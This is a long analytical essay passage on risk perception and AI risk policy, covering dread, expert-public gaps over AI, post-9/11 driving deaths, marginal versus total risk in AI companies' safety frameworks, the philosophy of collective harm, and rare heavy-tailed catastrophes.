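Slovic's 1987 article argues that the number of deaths in an accident can be a poor guide to its importance. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and enormous costs for the industry. Slovic attributes this reaction to people seeing an accident in an unfamiliar system as a sign that worse may follow.

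Paying more attention to a death caused by a new technology can be sound reasoning. If a new robotaxi fleet has had one death in 100 million miles and a second happens the next day, the best estimate of its death rate roughly doubles. One more death among the 36,640 on American roads in 2025 would raise the estimated rate for human driving by about 0.003%. Someone can therefore pay more attention to the robotaxi death without valuing the victim's life more, because it provides far more information about future deaths. The cars in a fleet also run much the same software, so a fault in one may exist in all of them, whereas one person driving drunk is almost no evidence about other drivers.

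The same reasoning limits how much novelty should count. A crash in which someone rear-ends a stopped robotaxi provides little evidence about the rest of the fleet. After ten billion miles and 100 deaths, one more death would raise the estimated death rate by only 1%. Safe miles are evidence too, so a person who worries more after every crash but never less after a long safe period isn't treating crashes as evidence.

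### How the public and AI experts rate AI

The largest gap between experts and the public in the 1970s was over nuclear power, and researchers have since found a gap over AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. The survey covered 71 short scenarios for the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated how likely, personally risky and useful 15 of these developments would be, and whether each would be good or bad overall.

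The next table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100, and then the weights that best predicted each group's overall verdicts.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Weight on risk | −0.361 | −0.195 |
| Weight on benefit | 0.703 | 0.623 |

A member of the public who rated AI's risks ten points higher than someone else, but its benefits the same, would on average rate its overall value 3.6 points lower. For an expert, the difference would be about two points. Benefits counted about twice as much as risks for the public and about three times as much for the experts.

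The public's average verdict on AI was more negative than the experts' because the public saw more danger and less use in the scenarios, not because it gives risk more weight. Each group's equation also has a starting value, which is −3.6 for the public and −10.1 for the experts. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives −10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2), or about −20, which is almost exactly the verdict the public gave.

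The survey can't show which group was right. Most of the scenarios were about the future, so there were no death records to check the ratings against, as there were for swimming or X-rays. The experts were AI researchers, not risk assessors, and their careers may have made them both better informed and more hopeful. The survey also left out the traditional scales for dread and the unknown. But the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity or escape human control than the experts did, while the experts thought it more likely to improve health.

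A general feeling about AI seems to have influenced many of the public's answers. People who saw more risk usually saw less benefit, and this correlation was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). In *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, Petrova (2026) connects this to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which liking or disliking something shapes how risky and useful it seems. The pattern may also have ordinary causes, since someone who expects to lose their job to AI has good reason to see both a large risk and a small benefit. Petrova adds that most of the data come from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, so views may have changed a good deal since.

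### When fear costs lives

The best-known evidence that dread can lead people into greater danger comes from the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tested whether Americans who avoided planes after the attacks died on the roads instead. He calls an unlikely event that kills many people at once a "dread risk". In contrast, preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and few people avoided hospitals as a result.

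Air travel fell between 12% and 20% in the last three months of 2001, compared with a year earlier. Americans had been driving 0.9% more than the year before, but over the 12 months from October the increase averaged about 2.9%. Driving grew most sharply on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips, with growth rising from 1% to 5.2% in the last three months of 2001. Driving returned to its usual pattern after about a year.

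Gigerenzer's baseline was the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine a month because 2001 had already been slightly worse. The 12 months after the attacks had 1,505 more fatal crashes than the baseline, which he converted into 1,595 deaths. That is about six times the 256 passengers he counts as killed on the four planes.

The extra driving seems too small to explain all these deaths. Growth in mileage rose by about two percentage points, and 2% of a year's roughly 36,000 fatal crashes is 720, less than half the excess. Long trips by tired drivers may be unusually dangerous, but rural interstates are generally safer per mile than other roads. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a non-experimental study can't rule out other causes. A toll of several hundred is easier to defend than one of 1,500, and would still exceed the number of passengers killed.

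Many of the people who switched to driving probably made a mistake by their own standards, since they wanted to arrive alive. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking a nonstop flight, so driving 1,000 miles would be about as dangerous as taking 80. Nobody knew in October 2001 whether more hijackings would follow, but flying would have had to become roughly 80 times as dangerous as usual for driving that far to be safer.

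Fear did not have this effect everywhere. After bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes also fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism may explain the difference. Ayton, Murray and Hampton found in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that Londoners used the underground less and cycled more after the bombings of July 2005. Over six months there were 214 more cyclist casualties than expected, a rise of 15.4%, but no detectable increase in car accidents. The damage depended on how people travelled instead. After a horrifying robotaxi crash, it would likewise depend on whether passengers took the bus or drove themselves home from a bar.

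The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a more general account of the error in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argues that people with strong emotions about a bad outcome focus on how bad it is and give too little weight to how likely it is. He cites an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 loss or a possible painful electric shock. For the loss, the typical answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the answers were $7 and $10. In another experiment, the amount people would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water stayed the same when the risk varied tenfold.

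These answers are hard to defend as considered judgements about values. However much someone hates electric shocks, a 99% chance of one is 99 times as large as a 1% chance. Sunstein worries that the public will demand expensive rules against unlikely harms, and that politicians can exploit the demand. People can also neglect probability in the other direction, by treating a risk as zero although it is considerable over a lifetime. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein concludes that sensible policy will follow the statistics and not ordinary people's perceptions.

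*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same German survey, found that risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the variation in how the public valued the 71 scenarios, and that likelihood had no significant relation to value. This result isn't probability neglect, because participants had been told to assume that each development came true before they judged whether it was good or bad, so they were right to leave out its likelihood.

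### What dread may be tracking

Slovic (1987) accepts that lay people sometimes lack information, but argues that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that risk assessments usually omit. This argument would be weaker if people's priorities came mostly from misjudging how many people each risk kills. Friedman (2014) tested this by having 3,000 Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. Their perceptions of the death tolls had a correlation of 0.82 with the true figures, but explained relatively little about which risks they wanted the government to address. Their priorities depended more on which victims they thought deserved more protection and where they thought government should intervene.

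Friedman's result weakens the claim that better statistics would lead the public to adopt the experts' priorities, but it does not show that the public's priorities are good. A majority can know the exact death toll and still consider some victims less deserving because of prejudice.

Some of the qualities that make people dread a hazard reflect real losses. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people a year across a country, and another wipes out a town of 1,000 once a decade. The average toll is the same, but the second hazard also destroys a community, including the neighbours and relatives who would otherwise have looked after the bereaved. A government could reasonably spend more to prevent it. How much more should depend on the size of these added losses, because money spent on protecting the town can't also be used to prevent scattered deaths. If the government accepted 1,500 scattered deaths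 to prevent the loss of the town, it would need to explain what justified the 500 additional deaths.

Adding a penalty for dread can also count the same deaths twice. People fear nuclear power partly because a single accident could kill thousands. An analyst who has already included such accidents in the expected number of deaths should not add a penalty for the same deaths just because people dread them. A penalty for the destruction of a community, or for risks that fall unfairly on one group, would not double count, since the expected number of deaths doesn't account for either.

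Fear is also a harm. Sunstein notes that some people refuse to fly because they don't want to spend the flight terrified, even though they know the danger is tiny. That may be a sensible choice, at least if they take the train instead. He also accepts that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard, and that focusing on the worst case may be wise when nobody can assign probabilities. This last exception matters for new technologies, where a precise estimate may rest on very little experience.

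Whether dread is an error therefore depends partly on the decision. A traveller choosing between a plane and a car for the same journey has little reason to prefer dying in one to dying in the other, so the driving deaths after September 2001 are strong evidence against following one's fear. They are much weaker evidence about whether a government should license a reactor or a new AI system, because that choice may also involve community losses, unfairness and poor estimates of disaster. The shock experiment is relevant to both kinds of decision, because a hundredfold change in probability should make a large difference whatever people value.

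### Do comparisons change minds?

If dread came only from wrong numbers, showing people the right ones should remove much of it. But *Improving Risk Communication*, which the Committee on Risk Perception and Communication wrote for the US National Research Council, says that comparisons can help people grasp an unfamiliar magnitude but cannot settle what risk is acceptable. It says that acceptability also depends on dread and on whether people chose the exposure.

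The guidelines that Covello, Sandman and Slovic wrote for chemical plant managers in 1988 reflect the psychometric research. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* lists catastrophic potential, dread, voluntariness, newness, familiarity and controllability as people's most important concerns, and warns that a comparison that ignores them is likely to fail. Driving without a seatbelt is a poor comparison for plant emissions because it is voluntary, familiar and under the driver's control. Peanut butter may be worse, since most people don't think of it as risky and parents may find the comparison patronizing. The three advise managers to admit that the company has an interest in seeming safe, to direct residents to independent experts and even to opponents' estimates, and to let residents decide what risks to accept.

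The manual's five-level ranking of comparisons came from experience, not from an experiment. Roth and colleagues tested the manual's sample statements, which a manager might use to explain the risks of a plant handling ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. They used seven measures of how acceptable each statement was, and none correlated with the manual's predictions.

Slovic and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the manual, replied that the test had used only one scenario, in which the manager was preparing to speak to a concerned community in a calm atmosphere. They expected comparisons of unrelated risks to do worse with an angry or distrustful audience, and wanted researchers to test other statements. In their mock asbestos trial, a critic's testimony cancelled the effect of a table of comparisons, which supported their view that such comparisons are easily undermined in a dispute.

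Later experiments gave these replies little support. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, repeated the test with more than 200 New Jersey residents and added a version in which the town was in conflict with an unfamiliar manager. The manual's ranking failed to predict people's preferences in either version. It also failed among participants who said the scenario made them angry or who often worried about pollution. Participants' preferences varied so much that no single ranking could have suited them all.

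Johnson (2004), in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, examined whether it matters if a comparison argues that the risk is acceptable, which Slovic and colleagues had considered critical. Some of the 303 participants read comparisons ending with a sentence that said the factory's risks should therefore be acceptable to them. This sentence did not lower their ratings of the comparisons. People who had not seen it were just as likely to think the manager was trying to persuade them, so a disclaimer about perspective may make less difference than Slovic and colleagues supposed. The comparisons also did not significantly reduce people's estimates of the risk, so people may find a comparison reasonable and remain just as worried. Among participants who read the added sentence, those given a scenario with conflict found the factory's risk less acceptable than those given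 a calm one.

*Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (Johnson, 2002) repeated the mock trial with the same materials and found the same pattern, but much weaker. The table and the critic's testimony each changed only a minority of judgements. People's backgrounds and general beliefs, such as how likely they thought a carcinogen was to cause cancer, had more influence. Citing forty thousand road deaths to a resident worried about robotaxis would probably have a similarly small effect.

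Johnson also tried a version in which the company's expert dismissed possible criticisms of the table in advance. Participants who heard this were less likely to change their minds when the critic spoke. This tactic could protect a bad comparison as well as a sound one. In the asbestos case, the critic had pointed out that the children did not choose the exposure and that the school might have had a safer alternative. Both points are still relevant even if the company's expert mentions them first.

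## Added risk and total risk

A city can judge robotaxis against human drivers because people were driving there before robotaxis arrived. A company about to release a powerful AI model will find it harder to choose a baseline, because other companies' models are already in use and may be dangerous too. If the company counts only the harm its own model would add, the figure may be very small. Every other company may find the same, while the total risk from all their models keeps growing.

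### When added risk is the right measure

Suppose a chatbot will explain how to pick a common lock, and hundreds of online videos do the same. Making the chatbot refuse would inconvenience people locked out of their own homes and prevent few burglaries, because burglars could watch a video instead. Withholding a product prevents only the harm that would not happen without it, so a developer deciding whether to withhold one needs to know the risk of that added harm, called its marginal risk.

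This reasoning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well behind.

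Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are too rare and context-dependent for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). But an experimenter can measure how much an AI model helps by giving two groups of students the same laboratory problem and letting one group use the model and the other only a search engine. The experiment doesn't require an estimate of how many people want to build a weapon.

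Other industries use marginal risk too. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Yet Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A new train usually replaces an old one, so total risk doesn't rise if the new train is no worse. But a second dangerous AI model usually operates alongside the first, so it can add to total risk even if it is no worse.

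### Two baselines for the same model

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines that developers use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline is a world that contains the riskiest AI systems now available.

In a hypothetical case, the chance of a certain kind of terrorist attack was 1% a year before modern AI. Existing models have raised it to 3%, and a new model would raise it to 3.1%. The new model would add 0.1 percentage points to the current risk, an increase of about 3%, but the total risk would be more than three times what it was before modern AI.

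Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. Withholding this model would probably achieve little, given the small figure, but the large one suggests that AI as a whole has become dangerous enough for governments to consider acting on all the models at once. A company that reports a 3% increase without stating the baseline may leave readers thinking that AI has hardly changed the risk. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. They recommend that developers state it, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable.

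A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American AI developers, points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If governments made every supplier of synthetic DNA screen its orders, for example, biological attacks might become harder than in 2023 even as AI improved. The Forum also worries that a developer bound to an old standard could fall behind less careful competitors. But it acknowledges that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one.

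### Ten small steps

Suppose a company may release a model only if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and each new model adds 5%. If the risk starts at *R*, it is *R* × 1.05ⁿ after *n* releases.

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

All ten releases pass, although the total risk has risen by about 63%. If the company had measured the increase from the starting level, the second release would have failed. If every release used the whole 10% allowance, the risk after ten would be about 2.6 times the starting level.

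The releases could come from different companies. If ten companies each released one such model a year, the total risk would rise by 63% in a year, even though no release added more than 5% to the risk at the time. A company could also avoid the limit by spreading an increase over several releases. A single release that raised the risk by 21.6% would fail, but four successive releases adding 5% each would pass and reach the same level. A limit on each company's yearly increase would prevent this, but the total could still grow quickly if there were many companies.

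The calculation assumes that nothing lowers the risk between releases, but defenders also use AI, for instance to find and fix software flaws. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk would end slightly below where it started. A comparison with the previous model cannot show whether defences are keeping up, so someone has to measure the total risk from time to time. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound, and they advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different release threshold.

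### What companies allow themselves

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six measured risk in some way against competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the company's statement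 that "we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a competitor offers limited reassurance. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's blocked 50%, OpenAI could block only 51% and still keep that promise. Preventing such a drop would depend on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether its models meet it.

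The clause may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI was still applying the framework when it announced two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had met the threshold.

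Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September. The September version still allows weaker security for a model whose abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. This is a fairly strong case for marginal reasoning, since guarding a model against theft achieves little if thieves can download an equally capable one.

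Meta's February 2025 framework has the strictest test of added risk. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be critical, because the catastrophe could happen with either one alone. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

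Before a company can relax its safeguards on these grounds, it has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that following suit would not raise total risk. Companies find it hard to establish how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections although it had not determined whether the model had definitely crossed the capability threshold that required them. A competitor's safeguards are even harder to assess because companies keep some of them secret.

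Whether total risk would rise depends on the kind of harm. Williams and colleagues consider a terrorist who can already get help from a competitor's model. Weaker safeguards on a second model would add risk unless the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely because models have different strengths.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to suicidal users, a worse chatbot elsewhere does nothing to protect them. Relaxing the first chatbot's safeguards exposes more people to bad answers, so total harm increases. The same applies to loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double the risk from one.

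Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, share GovAI's concern that these comparisons could lead the whole industry to weaken its standards. They scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They also recommend that companies state how much risk they will accept, so that outsiders can see when a company lowers its standards.

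### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic originally promised to judge its models by absolute risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But since October 2024 the policy had included an exception. If a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would add only a small amount of risk.

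Anthropic replaced the pledge on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Its main reason is that total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

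In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave some more practical reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. That made it difficult to persuade others to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND described in a report as "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

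These practical reasons do not by themselves support going ahead. A company that cannot secure a dangerous model could conclude that it should not build one. To justify going ahead, Anthropic must also claim that the world would be no safer, or less safe, if it alone stopped. That claim is a prediction about its competitors, and the company made it before the situation arose.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This is much less than a promise to pause, though the old promise also had an exception.

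Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, sets conditions on arguments from marginal risk. They apply if the company judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed the inclusion of both absolute and marginal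 risk in the company's August 2026 report.

The July policy also uses both baselines. One threshold concerns whether a well-funded team could use a model to develop a new biological or chemical weapon without the rare expert it would otherwise need. Anthropic judges this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It can therefore recognise a model as dangerous against the pre-AI baseline and still decide to proceed because competitors' models are just as dangerous. This is better than using a post-AI baseline throughout, because other companies' releases cannot change the result of the first assessment.

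The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it at least matches their protections. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which may be the most dangerous situation. In cases like that, Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

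### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

Philosophers have long studied the excuse that someone else would do the same harm anyway. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits later have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes any villager noticeably hungrier, but all the villagers still go without lunch.

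Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts. If it takes a hundred similar acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. On this view, if a model adds 5% to a risk, that 5% counts even when it is below a company's limit. The principle helps less when a harm either happens in full or doesn't happen at all, and when somebody else would certainly cause it. Glover thought that people who judge acts by their consequences should then look for side effects, such as the example an act sets for others.

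Derek Parfit examined similar cases in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. In his example, four people can rescue a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own, and a spare volunteer would take your place on the platform. Your equal share of the rescue would be 25 lives, which seems better than ten, but 110 people live if you go elsewhere and only a hundred if you join. Parfit argues that you should consider the difference you make, as a developer does when it measures marginal risk.

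Another mistake is to look only at the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. The group responsible, he says, is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is both gunmen, but under a literal reading of Meta's test neither would be responsible.

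Parfit also warns against ignoring tiny chances. If a reactor part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on a given day, and there are many reactors with many such parts, the world will soon have taken that chance a million times. The risks from the ten releases accumulate in a similar way.

It isn't always clear who belongs to the responsible group. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. To save him, four of the five companies would have had to protect him. Any four would do, so there are five different smallest groups, and Parfit's definition fits all of them. Courts in some jurisdictions avoid this problem by holding every company liable.

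A developer may also reply that one member of a group can't work out what to do from the fact that the group is to blame. If the others will carry on regardless, its withdrawal may save nobody and lose whatever good it could have done. This is a serious reply if the developer has taken every reasonable step to get the others to stop. It doesn't apply to a government that can stop all the developers at once. Such a government should use the combined risk, because its decision changes that risk.

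### Should companies stop using marginal risk?

Some critics want AI companies to stop using the concept of added risk altogether. They argue that people don't normally accept "others are being reckless too" as an excuse for endangering lives. A laboratory with poor security cannot justify the risk of starting a pandemic by pointing to another laboratory that is equally careless. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers do sometimes reason about added risk, since one more laboratory working with a familiar virus may add little, but such laboratories operate under strict regulation.

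The critics also think the figures would be alarming even if the reasoning were sound. Only a few companies build the most advanced models. If ten companies contributed equally to an unacceptable risk of human extinction, each one's tenth may still be unacceptable.

An objection to this argument is that risks don't always divide so evenly. Suppose five developers each have the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one catastrophe would be as bad as several.

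| Chance for each developer | Total chance with five | Total chance with four | Reduction if one withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 41.0% | 34.4% | 6.6 points |
| 50% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 3.1 points |

When the individual risks are small, each developer accounts for about a fifth of the total. When they are very large, one developer's withdrawal makes less difference, because the others would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore smaller if every developer has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe than if every developer has a 10% chance. It could be smaller still if the developers all use similar methods, which are either safe for everyone or unsafe for everyone. But an extra competitor may also make the others hurry and so raise their risks.

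The objection is right about the critics' arithmetic, but it also supports a better argument for their side. A limit on marginal risk would be easiest to meet in the most dangerous industry. In the last row, each of the five developers can say that withdrawing would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 3.1 percentage points, although it would fall by 96.9 if all five withdrew.

Marginal reasoning also treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed, although it may depend on what this one does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by going ahead whatever the others do, so an outside authority usually has to change the incentives. In a stag hunt, each would prefer to stop if it were sure that the others would stop too. If company leaders believe that their own projects have a large chance of killing everyone, including themselves, they may be in a stag hunt. They would then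 most need a reliable way to check that the others had stopped. A published promise to relax safeguards whenever a competitor does would make it harder for a company to assure the others that it will stop.

### Can a safer developer lower the total?

Many people who work at AI companies think their company's participation reduces the total risk, rather than adding only a little to it. In the terms used for robotaxis, they are claiming a negative marginal risk.

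A simple model shows how this could be true. Suppose the first company to build a very powerful system determines the outcome, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful company is first and 30% if a competitor is. If the careful company stays out, the total risk is 30%. If it takes part and has a 40% chance of being first, the total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%, or 22%.

The gain disappears if the careful company's entry makes everyone rush. If its own risk rises to 15% and its competitors' to 40%, the total is again 30%. Nobody can measure these effects reliably, and Williams and colleagues warn that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. More than one company may therefore believe it is the safest.

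The argument is less secure if the careful company weakens its safeguards to keep up. If it let its own risk rise from 10% to 30%, its participation would bring no benefit in the model. A smaller increase could still help. Allowing its risk to rise to 15% might improve its chance of being first from 40% to 60%, which would lower the total risk from 22% to 21%. But if its chance rose only to 50%, the total risk would increase to 22.5%. People who don't profit from the decision should scrutinize it, because it depends on such small differences between guesses.

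There is some evidence that a careful company can influence others. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. If Anthropic's example helped raise standards then, its decision to drop the pause commitment may help lower them. An estimate of the company's effect on total risk would have to include both influences.

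## Rare catastrophes and risks that are still growing

Developers have to guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Past deaths are a good guide to future deaths for some hazards, but not for epidemics, wars, or a technology whose abilities and use are growing. The small number of people AI has killed so far is therefore not a good reason to conclude, as some people do, that it is probably not very dangerous. Road deaths are more predictable. In 2025, 36,640 people died on American roads. Chance alone would typically move a yearly total of that size by about 190, or half of one per cent, so one year's toll is a good forecast of the next. The same is true of deaths from falls.

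### Why a record can mislead

One reason is that some harms multiply. One person's fall from a ladder doesn't cause other people to fall, but one person's infection can spread to others. If each case leads to *R* more, one case leads to *R*ⁿ new cases after *n* rounds. After 20 rounds, that is about a million if *R* is 2, but about 3,300 if *R* is 1.5. A modest error in estimating *R* can therefore change the predicted outcome about 300-fold.

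A hazard can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that most of its expected harm comes from rare, very large events. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that an event kills at least *x* people is (*L*/*x*)^α, where *L* is the size of the smallest event counted. If α is 0.5, events ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step before. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A random sample that included none of the very tall people would badly underestimate the average height.

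Multiplication is one source of heavy tails. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the growth rate of an epidemic can have a thin-tailed distribution while its death toll has a heavy-tailed one. Suppose the toll is *X* = *Le*^*G*, and the chance that total growth *G* exceeds *g* is *e*^(−α*g*). Then *X* exceeds *x* when *G* exceeds ln(*x*/*L*), which has probability (*L*/*x*)^α, the power law again. But multiplication and heavy tails can also occur separately. Earthquake sizes are heavy-tailed although earthquakes don't spread from person to person, and a disease with a well-measured *R* can multiply quite predictably.

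Even a harm with neither property can become worse than its record suggests if conditions change. For example, if a product's use and the deaths it causes each year both double annually, deaths in the eleventh year will be about ten times the yearly average for the first ten.

Old records can also overstate a risk when conditions have changed. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) found that the number of epidemics a year had varied ninefold since 1600. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu now comes about once in 400 years, compared with once in 235 years when conditions are assumed to be constant. If new diseases began to emerge three times as often, the interval would fall to 127 years.

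### Two hazards with the same average

Suppose a steady hazard kills 100 people every year, and a rare one has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average, but no 20-year record would show that average for the rare hazard. The chance that the record contains no deaths from it is 0.999²⁰, or 98%. In the other 2% of cases, the record contains at least 100,000 deaths, which is at least 5,000 a year, or 50 times the true average.

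Twenty years without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance of 14% or more, by the same reasoning as for a robotaxi fleet with no deaths. A chance just below that limit would still mean an average of about 14,000 deaths a year. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. Someone who initially thought the rare hazard equally likely to be real or imaginary would, after the 20 years, put the chance that it was real at 49.5%.

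Historians of war have the same difficulty. Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6 years until 1939 and about every 13 years afterwards. This difference could be due to chance, since 62% of the histories he simulated with a constant underlying risk contained a calm at least as long and as peaceful. The post-war pattern would have to last until about 2100 before it could be distinguished from chance. The record is also too short to rule out a modest fall in the risk of war. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, quotes an earlier writer who took nearly forty years of peace as a sign that wars were dying out, although a new war had just begun.

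### The death tolls of epidemics

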